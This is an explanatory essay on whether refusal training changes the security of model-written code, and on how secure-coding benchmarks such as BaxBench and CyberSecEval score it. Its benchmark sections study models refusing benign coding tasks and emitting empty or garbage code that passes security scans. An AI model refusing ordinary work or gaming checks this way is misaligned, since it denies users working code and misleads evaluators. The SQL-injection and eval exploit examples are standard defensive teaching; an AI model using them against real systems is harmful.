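# Whether harmlessness training changes the security of code that language models write

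## Two meanings of safety: refusing harmful requests and writing secure code

Large language models predict text, and writing software is one of their most common uses. Companies that release them as chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a bomb recipe or a piece of malware, and people call a model "safe" if it reliably does so. Programmers also use the word for code that an attacker cannot break. Whether a model trained to refuse requests for malware also writes more secure code depends largely on what the training consists of.

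### How a chat model gets its habits

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and code, adjusting its internal weights so that it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Much of the code comes from public repositories. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes one such collection, The Stack, which contains six terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given half a function, it writes a likely completion. Likely code is often insecure because, as *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, the weaknesses common in real software are also common in the pretraining data.

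Instruction tuning turns this into something that answers questions. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to make those responses probable. For an instruction *i* and a response made of tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i)$$

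The model imitates the demonstrations token by token. If a demonstration contains a security hole, the formula favours the hole along with everything else.

Preference training works from comparisons. A judge, human or AI, looks at two responses to the same prompt *x* and picks one. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, sets out the usual procedure: fit a separate reward model *r* so as to maximise

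$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where *y*_c is the chosen response, *y*_r the rejected one and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. With either method the model can learn only from differences that moved the judge. The judge in *Tulu 3* was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Code security had no score of its own.

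Harmlessness training is post-training that teaches a model to refuse or avoid content that someone has judged harmful. It mostly uses the methods described above with different data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language. At each turn the worker saw two responses and marked the more harmful one, and the model was trained to avoid such responses. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced people's harmlessness judgements with an AI's. Anthropic has since built on that approach. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, its model Claude uses a written statement of principles to generate training conversations and rank possible responses.

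OpenAI's version has an unusually explicit reward. For each safety-related prompt, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with a content policy. An answer that seriously violates the policy gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal gets little reward because *h* is low, so the model gets the most reward by giving whatever help the policy allows. The policy's topics include illicit wrongdoing (including biological and cyber risks), erotic content, hate speech and private data. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it teaches models to refuse requests that enable "clear cyber abuse" while still helping defenders.

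Some form of harmlessness training is now ubiquitous among frontier models, according to *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Post-training that includes it can reduce unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested Olmo 3, a small open model, at successive training stages on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% in the final chat version.

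### A flaw that passes the test

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the MITRE Corporation, is the standard catalogue of the types of weakness that underlie vulnerabilities. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 943 entries. SQL injection, CWE-89, is among the best known. Programs use SQL to query databases, and an injection happens when text from a user runs as part of the query.

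Suppose a programmer asks for a Python function that looks up a user's id and email address by name. Here is one answer:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

And here is another:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
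```

A functional test would put a user called alice in the database, call the function with "alice" and check that her record comes back. Both versions pass. Now let a visitor to the website type `' OR '1'='1` into the name field. The version that glues strings together sends the database this query:

```sql
SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the visitor receives the id and email address of every user. The version with the question mark is a parameterised query. It hands the database the command and the name separately, so the database looks for a person with that very odd name and finds nobody. (A tester who happened to try O'Brien would see the string-gluing version crash on the apostrophe, which is a hint that something is wrong. Many tests never try O'Brien.)

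The programmer's request gives a model no reason to refuse. The programmer mentions no victim or crime and asks for a function of a kind that programmers write every day. Under Yuan and colleagues' scheme, a model should answer a purely harmless prompt directly. Both functions are direct answers, and neither is hate speech, erotica or help with wrongdoing.

Current models still write insecure code in response to benign requests. Einstein and colleagues gave 250 benign coding prompts to recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and checked the code with a static analyser, which looks for known insecure patterns without running the code. Even when the prompt explicitly asked for secure production code and listed the relevant weaknesses, 23% of the outputs contained a detectable weakness. In 12.7% of cases, the code was vulnerable but passed its unit tests. The 23% is surely higher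 than the rate in everyday use, because the researchers selected scenarios that had already produced insecure code. The result shows that refusal training, which all these commercial models have had, is not enough to prevent the problem, but it doesn't show whether the training made the problem better or worse.

### Two properties under one word

Refusing to write malware and writing ordinary code without vulnerabilities are different properties, and a model could have either without the other. It might refuse every request for ransomware but always build SQL queries by concatenating strings, or it might write ransomware on demand but use parameterised queries throughout because it learned from well-written repositories. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that traditional safety alignment concentrates on rejecting malicious prompts, whereas secure coding needs its own training.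 They also test the two differently, using a static analyser to check the code and a language model to judge assistance with attacks. Meta's CyberSecEval, an influential test suite, also scores them separately.

The two properties sometimes overlap. In one example in *PurpCode*, a user requests a program that sends email and says to ignore security, and the trained model declines. But that user explicitly asked for the flaw, which no one did in the database example.

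### What harmlessness training might do to ordinary code

The hopeful view is that harmlessness training makes code more secure because a careful disposition carries over to programming. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document of principles that Anthropic uses in training, write that teaching even narrow behaviour "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". A model that learns from thousands of refusals not to harm third parties may also take care to protect the people whose records its code handles. *SecPI* (2026), drawing on earlier benchmark results, notes that reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) produce vulnerabilities about as often as other models, yet avoid them effectively when told to. They therefore have some security knowledge that they don't use by default, and a more careful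 disposition could lead them to use it. On this view, harmlessness training should reduce vulnerabilities on tasks that never mention security. It should also shrink the benefit of adding "make it secure" to the prompt, since the model would already be acting as if asked.

Developers do not choose which lesson a model generalises from its training. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model that must always recommend professional help, which may develop a tendency to put protecting itself above the person it is talking to. A model with that tendency might add a warning to the string-concatenation function without fixing the vulnerability.

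Another possibility is that harmlessness training has no effect on code security, because its signal so rarely concerns flaws in code. The data fit this well. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a safety dataset that went into both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The dataset sorts harmful prompts into 13 named categories. One of these, "cyberattacks", accounts for 1,599 of roughly 75,000 synthetic training prompts, but no category covers insecure code in reply to an innocent request. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 89,642 safety prompts among the 2,268,468 prompts in the instruction-tuning mix for the model's 7-billion-parameter reasoning version. That is about 4%, compared with about 30% for coding. For the largest block of coding data, the team kept responses that passed generated test cases, a kind of filter that both database functions would pass. Ji and colleagues worry more generally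 that benchmarks that reward working code may lead developers to put security second.

He and colleagues similarly observe that instruction tuning had reduced toxicity but that code security had received little attention. The tuned models they tested in 2024 wrote secure code only about 60% of the time. If harmlessness training does not affect code security, models with and without it should produce vulnerabilities at the same rate and improve by the same amount when asked for secure code.

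Preference training can affect how well a model writes code even when the training data contains little code. Bai and colleagues took models already tuned on Python and gave them their usual preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness, which contained no significant amount of code. Scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, rose for the larger models and fell for the smaller ones. The larger models' gain was modest, and giving the code model a well-chosen prompt without preference training did slightly better. When the prompt contained buggy code, the trained models did no better than before, so there was no sign that they had become more careful. Because the models were trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, the results can't establish which of them changed the scores.

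The pessimistic view, that harmlessness training hurts, starts from the fall in the smaller models. Researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". The training might weaken coding skill, and a model that programs worse may make more mistakes of every kind, including security mistakes. In that case more programs should fail their functional tests, probably most of all in small models. The training might also affect security knowledge. Knowing how an injection works helps in avoiding one, and a model trained to avoid anything resembling an attack might make less use of what it has learned about attacks. Vulnerabilities could then rise without a change in functional test results, and the model should also get worse at spotting or explaining weaknesses in other people's code.

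There is little evidence for the skill route. When Ettinger and colleagues added safety data to a basic training mix in small trial runs, the HumanEval score dropped from 35.4 to 31.7. But adding multilingual data, ordinary chat or instruction-following exercises lowered it further, so the smaller share of coding data explains the drop at least as well as the safety content does.

### The comparison that would decide

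Researchers could distinguish between these views by training the same base model twice, with identical instruction and preference data except that one run leaves out the harmlessness examples. Both versions would then write code for innocent requests like the one for the database lookup, and the researchers would check separately whether each program works and whether it contains the flaw. Repeating the test with "make it secure" in the prompt would show whether a difference comes from what the model tends to do or from what it knows. Each version would need several training runs because scores vary with the random seed.

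Substitutes are easier to find, but each lets something besides harmlessness training vary. Models from different companies differ in nearly everything. A base model and its chat version differ in all of post-training, of which harmlessness training is a small part. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* notes that even the clearly labelled Olmo 3 checkpoints differ in both data and objectives. Hobbyists publish "uncensored" versions of aligned models that seldom refuse, but the changes that reduce refusals can also affect other behavior, and *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) states that these models are not clean counterfactuals. Yuan and colleagues built a controlled pair with the same architecture, pretraining data and other training details, but the pair compares two styles of safety training, and they tested it on safety-related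 prompts.

*Tulu 3* comes closest to testing whether safety training changes code security. The team trained its 8-billion-parameter model on the full instruction-tuning mix and again without the safety data. Without that data, the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and HumanEval went from 86.2 to 84.5, a difference of about three problems out of 164. The team concluded that safety data was roughly "orthogonal" to other skills. This is weak evidence against a loss of coding skill, but it leaves the security question open because HumanEval checks only whether code works, and insecure code such as the string-concatenating function can work. Testing security as well would take little compute by the field's standards, since instruction tuning for the final 8-billion-parameter model took six hours on 32 graphics processors.

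## How code security is scored, and how refusals and broken code distort the score

Security is harder to test than the functional correctness that HumanEval measures, because a security test must determine whether any input an attacker might send could do damage. Researchers mainly estimate this by scanning the code with a static analyser, asking a language model to judge it, or running the program and attacking it. All three methods make mistakes, which could hide a small effect of harmlessness training on code security or create the appearance of one.

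### Static analysers and language-model judges

*TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 secure-coding benchmarks, ten of which use a static analyser, including Meta's CyberSecEval with its Insecure Code Detector. Static analysers apply a fixed library of rules and need no task-specific tests, which probably explains much of their popularity.

A flaw that matches no rule goes unnoticed. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that CodeQL, the analyser on which most studies in this field rely, can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In one of their examples, a model had to write a function that runs a backup script and logs the result. The function runs whatever script it receives without checking for malicious commands. Dai and colleagues count this as command injection, and CodeQL reports nothing. (It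 is a slightly awkward example. Running the script is what the task asked for, and whether that is a flaw depends on who gets to choose the script, which the instruction leaves open.)

Analysers also flag safe code. A crude rule against string-built queries would flag the database lookup even if earlier code had already restricted the name to a fixed list. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) scored programs with 41 CodeQL rules, then checked 40 of the programs by hand, including both flagged and unflagged ones. It found that the rules had flagged some safe code and missed some insecure code, and it treats the score as a proxy for security.

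Language models can check code in many programming languages without hand-written rules, but they can make many mistakes. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, tested several models on four collections of code with known flaws. On average, about four in ten of GPT-4.1's alarms were false, and it missed roughly a quarter of the real flaws. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 12%, but nearly half of its alarms were false. The small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B found 11% of the flaws, so a benchmark that used it as judge would pass most flawed code. Newer models are probably better judges.

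Damie and colleagues also object that the method is circular, since the benchmark exists to find out whether language models are reliable on security. In a study of harmlessness training, a further risk is that the judge, which reads the comments and warnings along with the code, will give credit for a cautious note above a vulnerable line.

### Running real exploits: BaxBench

A successful exploit leaves little doubt that a program is insecure, so *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests security by attacking the code that models write. In each task, a model must write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and handles users' requests. There are 28 scenarios, including a forum, a shopping cart and a calculator. The model has to build each one in 14 software frameworks across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. The prompt specifies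 what requests the program must accept and what it must return.

The benchmark starts each program in an isolated container and sends it requests. For the calculator, a model writing in Python might produce this:

```python
def compute(expression):
    return eval(expression)
```

A functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2`, gets 5 and passes. But `eval` runs any text as Python. One exploit sends a print command instead of a sum. If the server executes it, an attacker can run code there too (CWE-94, code injection). Another sends `10**10**10`, a number so large that calculating it ties up the machine (CWE-400, resource exhaustion). Other exploits have direct access to the application's database and search it for badly stored passwords. The exploits cover 13 weakness types, with an average of 3.3 per scenario. Security experts wrote the exploits and refined them on sample solutions from GPT-4o and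 from people. A program counts as correct if it passes every functional test, and as correct and secure if it also withstands every exploit.

Vero and colleagues tested 11 models in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 wrote the most working backends (60% correct), but exploits succeeded against half of those, leaving 30% correct and secure. The smaller o3-mini got 59% correct and had the highest correct-and-secure score, 35%. On average, exploits succeeded against more than half of each model's correct programs. Scores have risen a lot since. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) used the same scenarios in *AutoBaxBuilder*, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with 81% correct and 60% correct and secure. However, they left out the resource-exhaustion exploits, so the results are not strictly comparable.

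Von Arx and colleagues left these exploits out because they often proved spurious on inspection. They penalised programs for mishandling large volumes of data when the specification set no requirement for volume. Von Arx and colleagues also found and corrected two faulty functional tests in BaxBench. So even this kind of scoring sometimes fails a program that did what the task required.

BaxBench's larger weakness is that it misses attacks nobody thought to try. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new exploits for the 28 scenarios and ran them on the same programs. The new set marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the experts' set had. In six scenarios it covered additional types of weakness, such as operating-system command injection where BaxBench had tested only for path traversal, which tricks a program into opening files outside its own folder. The team checked all 71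 new exploits by hand and found one unsound, so most of the extra findings are presumably real. The new exploits also missed 164 programs that the experts' exploits had broken, mostly because they didn't test for plaintext passwords. A BaxBench pass therefore means that a program survived a particular list of attacks, and the true share of secure programs can only be lower than the share that passes. Some benchmarks try very few attacks. *MACGen* (2026) points out that CWEval, a widely used set of smaller tasks, tries a single trigger per task.

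Vero and colleagues still preferred exploits to static analysers, which miss some classes of flaw entirely and whose detection rates vary widely between languages and frameworks. They did use a commercial analyser, Snyk Code, to help inspect the sample solutions while developing the exploits.

Some tests that look like exploits never attack the program. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from an existing collection of real vulnerabilities and found that many of its security tests only searched the source text for a keyword or an error message. Adding a single comment line was enough to pass one of them. The team rewrote the tests, then checked each one by pasting the text of the correct fix into the vulnerable program as comments. They kept a test only if the program still failed it.

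### Three rates from one set of results

Once a test has a verdict on each program, researchers still have to turn the verdicts into a score. Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks. A model produces working code for *W* of them, and in *G* of those the test also finds no flaw. Separately, the security test scores *A* answers, working or not, and finds nothing wrong with *C* of them. Then

$$\text{secure rate} = \frac{C}{A}$$

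$$\text{functional-and-secure rate} = \frac{G}{N}$$

$$\text{secure-given-working rate} = \frac{G}{W}$$

The secure rate ignores whether the code does its job. The functional-and-secure rate is the share of all tasks on which a user gets what they need. The secure-given-working rate is the chance that code is secure given that it works. A simple identity connects the last two:

$$\frac{G}{N} = \frac{W}{N} \times \frac{G}{W}$$

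A change that makes working code more secure can still leave users worse off if it also makes less of the code work. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, criticise and revise its own answers on CWEval. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 59.8% to 75.9%, but the share of all programs that worked fell from 68.9% to 48.7%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 41.2% to 37.0%. The last change was not statistically significant, so self-criticism had no measurable net effect for users, although the first figure alone would suggest a large improvement.

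In one of their examples, a task required a program to run the command `ls -l`. The revised solution avoided the shell, which prevented command injection but made the program fail the functional test. In a similar case, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's revision switched to a stronger encryption mode, and the rest of the task could not decrypt the output.

If researchers draw several samples per task, they often report the chance that at least one of *k* samples is both working and secure. With *n* samples of which *m* qualify, that chance is

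$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. For *k* = 1 it reduces to *m*/*n*, the ordinary functional-and-secure rate. Larger values of *k* flatter a model, because a user who can't tell which of ten programs is the secure one gains little from its being there.

### What refusals do to the score

Suppose model A attempts 100 coding tasks and a static analyser flags 30 of its answers, so it scores 70%. Model B writes code of the same quality but refuses 20 of the tasks. On the other 80 it has the same 30% flaw rate, so the analyser flags 24 answers. If the benchmark counts every unflagged response as a pass, the 20 refusals also pass because they contain no code to flag, and they raise model B's score to 76%, six points above model A's.

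The table adds three more models. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that every program works unless it is empty.

| Model | Flagged answers | Secure rate, counting all 100 answers | Functional-and-secure rate | Secure-given-working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attempts everything | 30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B: refuses 20 typical tasks | 24 | 76% | 56% | 70% |
| C: returns 20 empty functions | 24 | 76% | 56% | 70% |
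| D: attempts everything, with fewer flaws | 24 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| E: refuses 20 unusually risky tasks | 18 | 82% | 62% | 77.5% |

From A to B, the secure rate rises, the functional-and-secure rate falls and the secure-given-working rate does not change. The secure rate alone does not distinguish B from D, the only model here that writes safer code. Excluding refusals corrects this for B, whose secure rate returns to 56 out of 80, or 70%.

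Even the secure-given-working rate is 7.5 points higher for model E than for model A, though the programs E does write are the same as A's. E refuses 20 tasks on which A would have written 12 flawed programs, so the tasks that remain are easier to get right. This case matters most for harmlessness training. If a trained model refuses innocent requests, it will presumably refuse the ones that look like hacking, such as running shell commands or handling passwords, and vulnerabilities are common in that kind of code.

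Refusals occur in current benchmarks. Wu, Ge and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 lost some attempts to Anthropic's content-safety rejections. Their benchmark counts a missing result as a failure, so the rejections lower the score. The same refusals would raise the score on a benchmark that counts unflagged answers as passes.

### Empty and broken code

Empty functions like Model C's also occur in tests of real models. Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a function that creates files with random numbers in them. The first answer worked but had path-traversal flaws in three places. They then applied CodeGuard+, a technique that steers the model's choice of tokens towards secure code. The new answer contained only the import statements and the function's opening line, so it would pass any scan. Dai and colleagues found that the four security techniques they tested often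 deleted the vulnerable lines or produced "garbage code" unrelated to the task. Earlier studies had missed this because they measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. When Wu, Du and colleagues trained a model for security, they penalised answers that were much shorter than the original, since empty code would always count as safe.

Larger programs can fail less visibly. Patir and colleagues found that many BaxBench answers never became a running application, so the exploits had nothing to attack. Counting those answers as secure would reward a model for writing servers that don't start. Wu, Ge and colleagues checked their own tests for this problem by running an agent that does nothing on 762 candidate tasks. The agent passed at least one of the two sets of tests on eight tasks, mostly because a service could not start without the missing code, and the team dropped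 the affected scenarios.

A table in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) shows such effects clearly because it reports the counts separately. In one run on the 28 BaxBench scenarios, a model wrote 26 working programs, of which 17 were also secure. Given a set of security requirements, it wrote 21 working programs, of which 18 were secure. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 65% to 86%, but the user gained only one program that was both working and secure. The number of programs whose security was not assessed rose from five to ten.

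Requiring every functional test to pass may be too strict, since a developer can often repair a nearly complete program. Dai and colleagues propose partial credit. A program with a detected vulnerability scores zero, and a clean one that passes a share *p* of its tests scores

$$\frac{e^{p} - 1}{e - 1}$$

so a clean program that passes half its tests gets about 0.38 and an empty one that passes none gets nothing. Damie and colleagues avoid broken code altogether by showing a model two versions of a function, one vulnerable and one fixed, and asking it to pick. That tests whether a model prefers secure code when it sees it, which is easier than writing it.

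### What a fair test of harmlessness training must record

For each task, a fair test should record whether the model refused, whether its code works and whether the code has the flaw. It should separately record programs that the security test could not assess. These records are enough to calculate all the rates above. Patir and colleagues recommend publishing the share of working programs alongside the functional-and-secure and secure-given-working rates. Studies of harmlessness training should also publish the refusal rate.

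Partial refusals need their own label. A model trained with a reward like Yuan and colleagues', which favours partial help over a curt refusal, might write most of a program and leave out the part that looks dangerous. Functional tests would record this as broken code, although harmlessness training, rather than poor programming skill, caused the omission.

To account for selective refusals like model E's, researchers can compare the two versions of a model only on tasks where both produced working code. Those tasks will be easier than average, but they are the same for both versions. If the harmlessness-trained version refuses more often but has just as many flaws on the shared tasks, the training has changed which programs it will write but not its coding habits. Fewer flaws on the shared tasks would be evidence that a careful disposition carries over to code.

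## Meta's CyberSecEval and its comparison of seven models

Meta released the first version of CyberSecEval in December 2023. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) used it to test how often seven models write insecure code and how often they agree to help with a cyberattack. They reported that models that are better at coding tend to write code that is less secure. If that is right, it complicates any study of harmlessness training, because a difference in coding skill between two models would show up as a difference in security. The evidence for this link is weaker than it looks, mainly because of how the team measured coding skill.

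### From insecure open-source code to a test

The insecure-code test uses the Insecure Code Detector, a static analyser that Meta wrote for it. Its 189 rules cover 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. Some rules are regular expressions, and others run on two existing analysis tools, Semgrep and weggli. The detector can analyse code that would not compile, which is useful because models often return fragments. It looks for coding practices that carry a security risk, but does not try to establish that an attacker could exploit a particular program.

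The team ran the detector over a large collection of open-source code and kept the places where a rule matched. They turned these into two kinds of prompt. For the autocomplete test, they gave the model being tested the ten lines before the insecure one and asked it to continue. For the instruct test, they had a language model turn the insecure line and the code around it into a plain-English request for code that does the same job, such as "Write me code to parse a CSV file in C". The detector then scanned each answer, which passed if no rule matched.

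If *P*ₐ of the *N*ₐ autocomplete answers pass and *P*ᵢ of the *N*ᵢ instruct answers do, the overall score is

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{P_a + P_i}{N_a + N_i}$$

This is a secure rate with every answer in the denominator, so refusals and broken code count as passes.

The tests are realistic because they come from real code, but a model may have seen that code in training, which Bhatt and colleagues list as a limitation. A model that had memorised the original file would reproduce the insecure line along with the rest.

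### What a 30% failure rate means

On average, the detector flagged 30% of the models' answers. To check the detector, the team labelled 50 answers per language by hand. Its precision was 96%, meaning that 96% of the answers it flagged really were insecure, and its recall was 79%, meaning that it flagged 79% of the insecure ones. These figures allow a rough correction. Of 1,000 answers, the detector flags 300, of which 288 are insecure. Those 288 are only 79% of the insecure answers, so there must be about 365 in all:

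$$\text{true rate} \approx \frac{0.30 \times 0.96}{0.79} \approx 0.36$$

The labelled sample was fairly small. If it was random, the recall figure could easily be six or seven points off, which puts the corrected rate between 34% and 40%.

The correction also assumes that the detector works equally well on every model's code, but Bhatt and colleagues report its precision and recall by language and overall, not by model. Suppose two models both write insecure code 36% of the time, and the detector catches 79% of the first model's flaws but only 70% of the second's, which are subtler. It would then flag about 30% of the first model's answers and 26% of the second's. Many of the gaps between models on this benchmark are no larger than that difference.

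The detector's recall is probably lower on everyday code, because CyberSecEval's prompts come from code it had already flagged and so tend to produce flaws it has rules for. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared other analysers' flags with the results of benchmarks' own security tests. On a benchmark of tasks whose solutions analysers tend to flag, the analysers caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, much like Meta's detector. Overall, though, they caught only a small part of the insecurity, and their flags were barely better than chance. On one benchmark, 80% to 83% of the programs they flagged were insecure, but so were 81% to 87% of all working programs. Meta's detector appears to do much better, since 96% of the answers it flagged were insecure, compared with about 36% of all answers. But Meta's labellers did not use security tests; they judged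 whether the code followed an insecure practice, which is close to what the detector's rules look for.

### Are better coders less secure?

Bhatt and colleagues wanted a measure of code quality to set beside the security score, because a model that writes unusable code can do well on security. They chose BLEU, a score invented for machine translation that measures how closely a text resembles a reference text. Let *p*ₙ be the share of the answer's runs of *n* consecutive tokens that also occur in the reference. The usual version is

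$$\text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where *b* is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. The reference here is the original open-source code, which is in the benchmark because the detector flagged it.

A single line of C shows the problem. Say the original code was this:

```c
strcpy(buf, name);
```

The function copies a name into a block of memory without checking that it fits, so a long enough name overwrites whatever comes next. A careful programmer might write this instead:

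```c
snprintf(buf, sizeof(buf), "%s", name);
```

A model that reproduces the original gets a BLEU score of 1 and fails the security test. If each word, string and punctuation mark counts as a token, the safer line scores

$$\left(\tfrac{6}{14}\cdot\tfrac{5}{13}\cdot\tfrac{3}{12}\cdot\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.25$$

so a model that writes it passes the security test and loses three quarters of its quality score. Over longer passages the effect is smaller, since most of the text has nothing to do with the flaw, but it always pushes in the same direction. In the autocomplete test, a model that predicted open-source code perfectly would have perfect "quality" and a pass rate of zero. Some negative correlation between BLEU and security is therefore built into the benchmark.

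Per-model figures for four models appear in *insecure code*, a results file for the benchmark's leaderboard. Each model answered 1,916 prompts of each kind. Adding up the counts for the eight languages, and averaging the BLEU scores (here out of 100) by number of prompts, gives this table:

| Model | Autocomplete: flagged | Autocomplete: BLEU | Instruct: flagged | Instruct: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
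| Code Llama 13B Instruct | 24.2% | 14.0 | 35.1% | 11.4 |
| Code Llama 34B Instruct | 27.2% | 15.2 | 37.5% | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.5% | 16.1 | 38.9% | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | 36.5% | 21.4 | 40.1% | 12.7 |

The order of the models fits the claim exactly on both tests, but it also fits the worry about BLEU. On autocomplete, GPT-4's text is much closer to the original than any other model's, and its failure rate also rises most there. On the instruct test, where the models aren't given the preceding lines, both the BLEU scores and the failure rates are close together.

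Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem of insecure code with CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which they call the most capable coding model they tested and which passed 75% of the tests. This example fits poorly with their claim that more capable models write more insecure code, because its 25% failure rate is below the 30% average. The leaderboard file gives the same model a worse result, with 32% flagged over both tests, slightly above the average. The 75% may come from another run, or mainly reflect the autocomplete test, where the leaderboard's pass rate is 73%. Calling it the most capable model also makes sense only if the comparison leaves out GPT-4.

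The team adds that the trend holds within individual languages, and that models did worse on security in the languages they were better at. The leaderboard supports the first claim on the autocomplete test, where GPT-4 has the highest failure rate of the four models in all eight languages. On the instruct test, GPT-4 has the highest rate in only five languages and the lowest in C#. The leaderboard gives little support to the second claim. Java fits it, with high BLEU scores and high failure rates. But on autocomplete, C# has high BLEU scores and few flagged answers, while Python has the lowest BLEU score for three of the four models and, for GPT-4, the most flagged answers of any language (50%).

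Some of the trend remains with a better measure of coding skill. *LLMSecCode* (2024) reran the instruct test on compressed copies of the two Code Llama models and also tested them on HumanEval, which runs the code they write. The 34B model scored higher on HumanEval (48.2% against 43.9%) and was again less secure, with a pass rate of 66.6% on the instruct test against 70.2%. Across a larger group of models, Llama 2 7B Chat, a small general-purpose model, was the most secure, and DeepSeek Coder 33B was the best coder.

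The rerun also gives an idea of how stable the scores are. Meta's own pass rates for the two Code Llama models were 64.8% and 62.3%. The same models scored four or five points higher in the rerun because of compression and whatever else differed in the setup. That difference is about as large as the gap between Code Llama 13B and GPT-4 on the instruct test.

There are at least two explanations for what remains of the trend. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that models that are better at learning patterns from their training data also learn more of the insecure ones. *LLMSecCode* suggests that models that are weak at coding sometimes answer with text instead of code, and text can't contain a vulnerability. Functional tests could help to separate these explanations, since only the first predicts that better coders will have more flaws in code that works, but CyberSecEval has no such tests.

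### What the seven models can show about harmlessness training

The seven models come from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, and all were apparently chat or instruct versions. The four in the leaderboard file certainly were. The other three were presumably Llama 2 Chat models, because *LLMSecCode* notes that Meta did not test the smallest Code Llama, and both the instruct test and the cyberattack test need a model that responds to requests. Without a base model, the study cannot compare models before and after post-training. It can at most compare models that had different amounts of harmlessness training.

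Llama 2 Chat and Code Llama Instruct are the natural pair to compare, since Code Llama is Llama 2 trained further on a large amount of code. The second half of CyberSecEval gives some idea of how they differ in harmlessness. Security professionals wrote sentence fragments describing attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The team added opening phrases such as "As a security tester" and used Llama 2 70B Chat to reword the results for variety. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories. Another language model classified each answer by whether it would help an attacker, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 84%.

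On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests, or about 59% after the same correction as before. They complied less often with plainly hostile requests, such as for help hiding on a compromised machine, than with ambiguous ones, such as for help scanning a network. Code Llama complied more often than Llama 2. To explain this, Bhatt and colleagues guess that Code Llama's coding skill makes it more able to help and that it may have received less safety conditioning.

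Code Llama also seems to have written less secure code. If the leaderboard figures match the original run, the other three models must have averaged about 25% flagged answers for all seven to average 30%, compared with 30% and 32% for the two Code Llama models. *LLMSecCode* reports a 76.5% pass rate for Llama 2 7B Chat on the instruct test, which is consistent with this. So in this pair, the model that refuses more attacks also has fewer flagged answers, as the hopeful view of harmlessness training predicts.

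But this is poor evidence for that view, because the better-behaved model is also worse at coding. Llama 2 Chat may write code that looks less like its training data, return no usable code more often, or refuse some of the prompts. Any of these would raise its pass rate even if its disposition were no more careful. The guess about safety conditioning doesn't settle the question either, because Bhatt and colleagues offer it to explain compliance with attacks and didn't test it by varying the conditioning.

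### Later versions

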